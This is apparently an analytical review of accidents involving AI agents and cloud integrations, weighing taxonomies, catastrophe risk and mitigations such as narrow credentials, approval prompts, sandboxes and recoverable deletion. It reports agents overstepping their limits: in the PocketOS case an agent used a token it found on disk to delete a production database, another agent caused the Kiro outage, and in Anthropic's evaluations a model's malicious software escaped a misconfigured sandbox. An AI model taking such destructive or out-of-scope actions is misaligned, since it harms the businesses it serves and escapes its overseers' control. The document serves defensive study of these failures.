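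By this method, a conventional software team and a team that uses some AI have no low scores, while a team built around agents has five out of 15. Giving the neglected areas an owner removes all five. This result gives only limited support for assigning owners, because it follows from Iyer's assumption that teams built around agents lack owners for those areas. Iyer acknowledges that the main finding fails without this assumption. The finding also depends on excusing conventional teams from failures that only agents can cause. When Iyer scores every team on every failure, the conventional team does worst.

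The framework has had little testing against real cases. Iyer matches each cluster to one public incident, which shows that such failures happen but not that the clusters cover most of them. Three senior engineering managers also reviewed the framework and recognized nearly everything in it, with 90 of 94 ratings positive. Two said they wanted the proposed fix for boundary failures but did not expect it to happen.

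### Agents that decay

Levy and Berger list nine failure classes for long-lived agents, including permissions, ownership and governance. Their governance check covers the agent's place in the company inventory, its history and the rules for retiring it. Their checks also help to audit ingestion jobs.

Levy and Berger tried the classes on six scenarios they wrote themselves, such as a missing source document and an agent with no owner. An AI auditor reached the expected conclusion in all six. Because Levy and Berger also wrote the expected answers, this shows that the checks are usable but doesn't show that they would catch real failures. They leave a test on independently reported failures to future work.

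| Case | Human-agent interaction taxonomy | Iyer's risk architecture | Classes for long-lived agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot mail | Partly, no, partly: boundary violation | Partly, partly, partly: a tool departs from its stated behavior | Partly, no, partly: retrieval |
| Google API keys | Partly, yes, partly: overextended authority | Partly, yes, partly: a tool departs from its stated behavior | No, no, no |
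| Meta's forum post | Yes, no, partly: boundary violation | Partly, partly, partly: unauthorized tool access | No, no, no |
| PocketOS | Yes, partly, partly: no timely intervention | Yes, partly, partly: irreversible action out of scope | Partly, no, no: permissions |
| AWS Kiro | Yes, yes, partly: overextended authority | Yes, partly, partly: irreversible action out of scope | Partly, no, no: permissions |
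| Anthropic's evaluations | Partly, no, partly: boundary violation | Yes, partly, partly: unauthorized tool access | No, no, no |

Three of these 18 combinations explain the organizational cause, while none of the 36 combinations for the other classifications did. Two of the three concern Google's keys. Wang and colleagues had agents in mind, but their definition describes almost exactly what happened to the keys. Iyer adds that risk can change when a company has deployed nothing new.

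Levy and Berger's classes do badly on these cases, even though they name ownership. Their permission check verifies that the access an agent needs still works, and the token at PocketOS did work, so it would have passed. The classes are designed for agents that gradually stop doing their job, while most of the test cases involve agents that could do too much. The classes would be more useful for finding an ingestion job with no owner, or the misplaced price file, because the retrieval check compares search results with the material somebody expected.

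The scores are open to dispute, especially for Google's keys, a case that a strict scorer could exclude because no agent was involved. The Kiro outage would then be the only case with an explained cause, and its facts are contested.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, draw a simpler distinction between failures of the model and failures of the system around it. They classify the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations as a system failure.

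### Whether low severity excuses the gaps

The best defense of these gaps is that integration accidents do too little damage to matter. Shah and colleagues set their threshold at harm to humanity, and no known integration accident comes close. A research program with that aim can reasonably focus on misuse and misalignment. This defense doesn't apply to a company that uses the same four areas to sort its own incidents, because losing a customer database can ruin a company without harming humanity.

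A misused data flow can also cause harm that falls short of catastrophe but affects people across a whole country. Iyer's example of a boundary failure is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system treated averaged income estimates as exact and claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in debts that people did not lawfully owe. There was no attacker and, as Iyer notes, no machine-learning model. Whether it was an integration accident depends on whether the officials responsible believed the estimates were accurate.

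Severity also depends on where the fault occurs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the likely consequences of failure. It puts healthcare and critical infrastructure in the top tier, where harm may be irreversible, and code deployment and financial accounts one tier down, where harm is serious but recoverable. PocketOS and Kiro belong in the second tier, and none of the six test cases clearly belongs in the top one. The record so far therefore provides little evidence of what the same faults would do in a hospital.

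Syed and colleagues also rate a cloud misconfiguration that leads to data loss as "critical", the same rating they give to an agent that runs an attacker's code. This is weak evidence for taking accidents seriously, because they describe the ratings as illustrative and have not validated them.

### The case for catastrophe

The argument that such accidents could become catastrophic has three main parts: speed, shared systems and the spread of agents into infrastructure.

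Agents can finish a harmful action before anyone reacts. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Highly autonomous agents were involved in 54 of these, but in only about a third of all the incidents. This is unsurprising, since people step in less often when agents are autonomous, but it shows that the danger is more than theoretical.

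Software caused losses at this speed long before AI agents existed. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital updated its trading software but missed one server. The update gave an existing setting a new purpose, but on that server the setting switched on code the firm no longer used. That code sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. By the time staff stopped it, Knight had lost so much money that it needed a rescue from investors, and it soon merged with a rival.

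Knight's loss passes the three-question test. Nobody attacked the firm, its staff believed every server had the new code, and updating the missed server would have prevented the orders. It also resembles the Google case, in which a new use for an old key made a leftover dangerous. But it is a precedent for a company's ruin, not for a catastrophe, because the stock market survived and most of the loss fell on Knight.

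Bengio and colleagues describe how a few general-purpose models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them. They also say that agents using the same model or tools may fail in the same way at the same time, though there is still little evidence of such failures among deployed agents.

The evidence is better for shared faults in the platforms around the models. One change at Google gave thousands of published keys access to Gemini, and one fault at Microsoft stopped the mail filter for unrelated customers. In both cases, many organizations held the same wrong belief at once because they relied on the same provider. Neither caused a disaster, partly because each fault gave access without making any agent take a destructive action.

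The last part of the argument is about what agents control. Bengio and colleagues say an agent's failure could be especially serious in settings such as energy management and financial services. They also cite a survey of 67 agents from December 2024, most of which wrote software or operated a computer for their users. Agents are much more widespread now, but the power-grid accident that Shah and colleagues describe is still hypothetical.

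Accidents with other technologies show that organizations can cause mass deaths without an attacker or a rival to beat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people. But the laboratory was handling something that could kill at a distance, so the comparison holds only for AI agents that control something comparably dangerous, which a sales agent does not.

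### The case against

Most of the recorded harm is local and recoverable. In five of the six test cases, the damage was temporary or unproven. Anthropic's evaluations are the exception, because a model's malicious software ended up on other organizations' systems.

None of Cyera's 188 incidents without an attacker was a catastrophe. That is reassuring, but it is hard to say how much. If these were a random sample, catastrophes could still make up as much as 1.6% of such incidents, which is far too high to be comforting. A true rate of 1.6% would produce none in 188 about 5% of the time.

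However, the 188 are not a random sample. Small accidents often stay private, whereas a catastrophe would be almost impossible to hide, so underreporting strengthens the skeptics' case that catastrophes are rare. If there have really been 100,000 such accidents and no catastrophe, the limit falls to about 0.003%. But this evidence comes only from agents with the powers they have had so far, and it cannot show what will happen if companies give them control of more dangerous systems.

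Skeptics can also argue that organizations learn from small failures before they have large ones. For example, Amazon made peer review mandatory after the Kiro outage, AISI stopped giving models open internet access by default, and Google eventually blocked unrestricted keys from using Gemini.

The repairs can be slow, though, and they don't always reach other companies. Google's fix came almost seven months after Truffle Security reported the problem. Neither the Replit deletion nor the earlier loss of a Railway customer's database prevented the accident at PocketOS. Learning from small failures works best when the organization that had them would otherwise have the large one too, and is less reliable when a customer gets the warning but the fault is in a provider's product.

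### From the known cases to a catastrophe

A catastrophe would require several conditions to hold at once, not just a more severe version of one mistake. The known cases meet only some of those conditions.

| Step | What the known cases show | What a catastrophe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Owners misjudge what a connection permits | A connection to something that many lives depend on, or to a platform that many organizations share |
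| Trigger | At PocketOS, an agent used excess access during a routine task | Nothing more |
| Spread | Google's change affected many companies, but strangers had to exploit it | Agents that act on the fault at many organizations at about the same time, or one agent that can reach them all |
| Time to react | By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds | Harm that outruns both people and automatic limits at every site |
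| Recovery | The host still had a copy of the data | Backups that fail too, or injuries and deaths that nobody can reverse |
| Response | Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack but restored most traffic in about three hours | Confusion that lasts long enough for essential services to run out of alternatives |

The known cases fully meet only one step, the trigger. A larger, hypothetical version of the PocketOS accident shows what they lack on the other steps. Suppose a hosting company runs its own maintenance agent, and its engineers believe the agent's token works only on test volumes when it actually works on every customer's volumes. A single cleanup could delete thousands of live databases and the backups stored beside them.

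That would be an enormous accident but probably not a catastrophe. The host might have copies at another site, as Railway did, and most of its customers could survive a few days without their data. Many people would die only if the customers included services such as hospitals or emergency dispatchers, those services could not work without the database, and the copies elsewhere also failed.

Multiplying the chances of the steps can mislead, because the steps may share a cause. In the PocketOS case, the missing delay and the placement of the backups were both features of the same hosting service, so one company's design weakened two steps at once. If one accident in ten met each of the five unmet conditions, the share meeting all five would be one in 100,000 if the conditions were independent, but one in ten if a single cause satisfied them all. The true figure for any real system must lie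 between such extremes, and nobody has the data to say where.

The calculation does indicate which systems deserve the closest attention. An agent with excessive access to one company's records can do serious but limited harm. The same excessive access is much more dangerous where one provider controls the live service, the limits on the agent and the backups for many organizations that people need to survive.

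## Reducing the risk and checking that it fell

A company can rarely change how its providers design their services, but it can control most of what its own agents can reach. The seven steps in the table are in order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a company has to know that a token exists before it can narrow the token's permissions.

The middle column lists cases where the result would depend on how carefully people carried out the step, or where the step would only have reduced the damage. The Google case again covers the exposure, not the bills that followed.

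| Step | Would have stopped | Might have stopped or reduced | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List agents and connections, each with a named owner | None | Google API keys, PocketOS, AWS Kiro | Copilot mail, Meta's forum post, Anthropic's evaluations |
| 2. Make credentials expire | None | Google API keys, PocketOS | Copilot mail, Meta's forum post, AWS Kiro, Anthropic's evaluations |
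| 3. Narrow scopes to operations and environments | Google API keys, PocketOS, AWS Kiro (on Amazon's account) | Meta's forum post | Copilot mail, Anthropic's evaluations |
| 4. Review new capabilities against everything already connected | Google API keys | Meta's forum post, PocketOS, AWS Kiro | Copilot mail, Anthropic's evaluations |
| 5. Require approval for irreversible actions | None | Meta's forum post, PocketOS, AWS Kiro, Anthropic's evaluations | Copilot mail, Google API keys |
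| 6. Make deletion reversible and keep backups apart | PocketOS | AWS Kiro | Copilot mail, Google API keys, Meta's forum post, Anthropic's evaluations |
| 7. Rehearse recovery | None | PocketOS, AWS Kiro | Copilot mail, Google API keys, Meta's forum post, Anthropic's evaluations |

### Listing, expiry and scope

The laboratory supplier's list should include every data source, tool and credential as well as the agents, with a person responsible for each. According to Fortune, Amazon attributed one outage on its shopping site to an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A list of agents alone would have left out the wiki.

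The main difficulty is keeping the list current, since it is out of date as soon as somebody adds a connection. Automatic tools help but miss some things. Google's AI Studio shows only the projects somebody has imported, and its key page displays at most 100 keys. Credentials also turn up in places a company may not think to search. PPC Land reports that the security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 mobile apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them.

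Next, every credential should stop working after a set time unless its owner renews it. If tokens last only an hour, an agent is unlikely to find a working one on disk, but the company needs a program that issues replacements automatically. Because that program can create credentials, it is one of the most dangerous entries on the list. This illustrates Perrow's point that safeguards add parts that can fail. People can renew 90-day credentials by hand, but a forgotten renewal can stop a service.

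Old credentials should come first, because a key made before an organization blocked new keys still works (Stevens, 2026, *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data*). Expiry would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if Crane's token had expired once the work on web addresses was done. It would have helped even less with the Google keys, because a live map needs a key. The website's owner would have renewed it, and an unrestricted replacement would have had the same problem.

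The third step is to limit each credential to the operations and environments its task needs. A token that covered only web addresses would have protected PocketOS, and a key restricted to Maps would not have worked with Gemini. The service that holds the data should enforce the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that filters on an agent's commands are unreliable. If a filter blocks the usual delete command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python.

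Narrow limits take up staff time and lead people to look for workarounds, because tasks fail until somebody adjusts the permissions. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. The host then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Staff would have less reason to turn it off if they could quickly get extra access for a few hours.

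### Reviewing new connections

A new connection should trigger a review of what it makes possible in combination with existing ones. Checking every combination takes too long, so reviewers can work from narrow rules, such as one that keeps minimum prices out of emails to customers. Changes that look minor should trigger a review too, including enabling a service, adding a folder or letting more people read an agent's output.

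The review delays new connections, so the company has to choose which ones to allow before it. It could let a tool that only reads public information start at once but hold back any tool that reads private data or can send, publish or delete.

Checking the existing keys before enabling Gemini would have caught the Google exposure. At Meta, reviewers might have noticed that some of the forum's readers could change access to sensitive data. At PocketOS, a review would have helped only if it had covered the files on the user's machine as well as the approved tools.

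The review has to happen before the agent acts, because a person who approves a single action may not have the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain that information. A manager asked to approve the centrifuge offer would see a price, but not that it came from a confidential file.

### Asking a person to approve

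Asking people to approve an agent's actions reduces risk only if they reject the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. For a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

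Asking less often should therefore help, but even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. They were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. But they may reject a plan only because they want something different, not because they spotted a danger.

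Many people avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically. In most cases, these rules let the agent run any Python program or do something equally broad.

Anthropic's alternative, a second model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the model also blocked nearly all the commands that people rejected. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

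Letting users set rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote standing rules than among those who decided on each action separately. The rule writers chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these rules, people had approved 133.

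*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them, then blocking the most dangerous, allowing the low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. Categories that are too coarse block safe work, while ones that are too fine are hard to maintain.

Letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox also reduces permission prompts. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cautions that it works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. The sandbox in Anthropic's own evaluations was not configured correctly.

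When a prompt does reach a person, it should make clear whether the action can be undone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may be tired of answering.

### Undoing mistakes and rehearsing recovery

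Because approval is unreliable, a company also needs a way to undo actions that people wrongly approve. For deletions, it can keep the data for a set period before erasing it permanently. If a company deletes 2% of its stored data each day, a two-day delay adds about 4% to its storage, while a 30-day delay adds about 60%. A delay also keeps data that the company may need to destroy at once, such as a customer's record after a privacy request.

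Even a short delay would give users time to catch many accidents. Zhong and colleagues found that, in reports showing when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% only later. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report harm they never notice. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable.

The best experimental evidence for reversibility comes from a file system built by Zhong and colleagues that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents found and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. The researchers tested their own system on tasks they designed, but the results suggest that an undo function need not slow the work down.

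Backups should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open, which means paying for a second copy and managing another set of credentials. Backups and deletion delays can't undo a disclosure, so they would not have helped with Copilot, Meta's forum post or the Google keys. The supplier could make its emails partly reversible by holding each offer for ten minutes before sending it, but somebody would have to check the price during that time.

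The last step is to restore a live system from its backups on a separate machine, without using anything the accident would have destroyed. Restoring one database each month takes less work than restoring everything, but it may miss a dependency between two systems. A rehearsal at PocketOS would have shown that the newest copy the company could find was months old. At AWS, practice might have shortened the Kiro outage.

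The same schedule should include tests of the safeguards. The Copilot fault is in the last column of every row because customers had already set the correct rule, but Microsoft's software failed to apply it. Regular tests with a planted message could have found the fault sooner, though they would not have prevented it. In Anthropic's evaluations, trying to reach the internet from inside the test network would have revealed the open connection before any model used it.

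### What Railway, Google and Amazon changed

All three companies made repairs that address the cause of their accidents, but none appears to have published figures on whether accidents became rarer.

Within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave volumes deleted through its API the same 48-hour recovery period as those deleted through its dashboard. It also delayed deleting their backups, as Abdelwahab explains. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have undone it under the new rule. The delay does not protect against a command that erases records inside a working database.

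Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach. An agent could use a permitted tool on the wrong target, though Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed list of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". Railway still offers tokens that cover a whole account, and an agent could find one in a file, as the PocketOS agent did.

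Google began replacing its standard keys with "auth keys", each tied to a service account and restricted to Gemini by default. In May 2026, it blocked long-dormant unrestricted keys from using Gemini, and in June it blocked the other unrestricted keys. Truffle Security says this fixed the central fault, because enabling Gemini no longer turns an old, unrestricted Maps key into a Gemini key.

Google had planned to reject all standard keys by September, but it removed the notice of this plan from its documentation around September 26, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the documentation. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide updated on November 29, still describes Gemini as rejecting only unrestricted standard keys, so Google has apparently postponed or dropped the second half of the replacement. Old unrestricted keys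 also still work for other Google services that a customer enables later, so another service could create the same problem.

Customers who misapply the fix could leave Gemini exposed. In a forum announcement, Google told owners of unrestricted keys to restrict them to Gemini or create new ones. If a key was already published on a website to load a map, restricting it to Gemini would break the map but still let strangers use Gemini with the key. New keys come in a different format, and in *Request to Restore Standard ‘AIza’ API Key Format for My Account*, a customer asks for the old format back because other companies' tools reject the new one.

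Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after the Kiro outage, and The Decoder reports that it also trained staff. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If reviewers missed dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, two people deciding independently would catch only 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, of them. People probably review a colleague's production change more carefully than they click through a prompt, but Amazon has released no results.

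The later outages on Amazon's shopping site do not show whether this repair worked, because Amazon says AWS was not involved. Amazon also told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

### A taxonomy entry for integration accidents

None of the security lists explained how people came to be wrong about a connection. An entry that explained this could use the definition of an integration accident, extended to cover latent exposures, and require five facts about each case.

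| Field | What to record | Google API keys |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The change or ordinary action that made the connection dangerous | A developer enabled Gemini in a project with a published, unrestricted key |
| Faulty belief | What the owners believed and what led them to believe it | They thought a stranger could do little with the key, because Google had told developers to publish it and did not warn them when its access changed |
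| Owner | Who could correct the connection, and who could correct the belief | The customer's project administrator; the Google team that let Gemini accept the keys |
| Control | What would make the connection match the belief, and who must do it | The administrator restricts the key to Maps; Google's team makes Gemini reject unrestricted keys |
| Evidence needed | Dated records of the belief and the access, with separate evidence of any harm | The dates of the key and of Gemini's activation, Google's advice at the time, a test request to Gemini, and usage logs |

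Recording the faulty belief in its own field leads to a broader repair than replacing one key. An investigator who records that Google gave no warning would look for other services that accept old keys without giving a warning.

The entry fits the Google case partly because its design draws on the six test cases. A fair test would use new incidents and two independent coders.

### Measuring improvement

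Counting accidents is a slow way to find out whether the steps worked. If accidents are independent, a company that averages one a year has about a 37% chance of a year without any, and halving that rate raises the chance only to about 61%. The company therefore also needs to track measures that change sooner.

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credentials with an owner who can explain what they permit | Rises | A search that finds forgotten credentials lowers the share |
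| Time taken to revoke a credential after its last necessary use | Falls | An average may leave out credentials that nobody has revoked |
| Share of credentials that expire | Rises | Automatic renewal can keep unnecessary access alive |
| Share of destructive operations that staff have undone in a test | Rises | The dashboard may allow an undo that the API does not |
| Share of planted faults that people or tools catch | Rises | Staff may learn to recognize the tests |
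| Time taken to restore a working system | Falls | A small test system may be easier to restore than the live one |

Suppose the supplier knows of 200 credentials, of which 150 (75%) have owners. A search finds another 100, of which only ten have owners. The share with owners falls to 160 out of 300, or 53%, although the supplier now knows more about its risks. So it should report the newly found credentials separately.

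Two independent searches can help estimate how many credentials are missing from the list. If one finds 120, the other finds 100, and 80 appear in both, the estimated total is 120 × 100 ÷ 80 = 150. Together the searches found 140 different credentials, so about ten are missing. The actual number missing is probably higher, because a credential that is hard for one search to find is often hard for the other.

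To measure revocation time, staff should keep trying the revoked credential until it stops working. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that in ten trials by the security firm Aikido, deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. Usage records can also be incomplete. Google's usage metrics for service accounts leave out requests made with its new auth keys, so someone relying on those metrics could mistake an active account for an unused one.

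A company with many agents could also test one of the seven steps by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams. After six months, an auditor who does not know which teams adopted the step would spend the same amount of time looking for latent exposures in every team.
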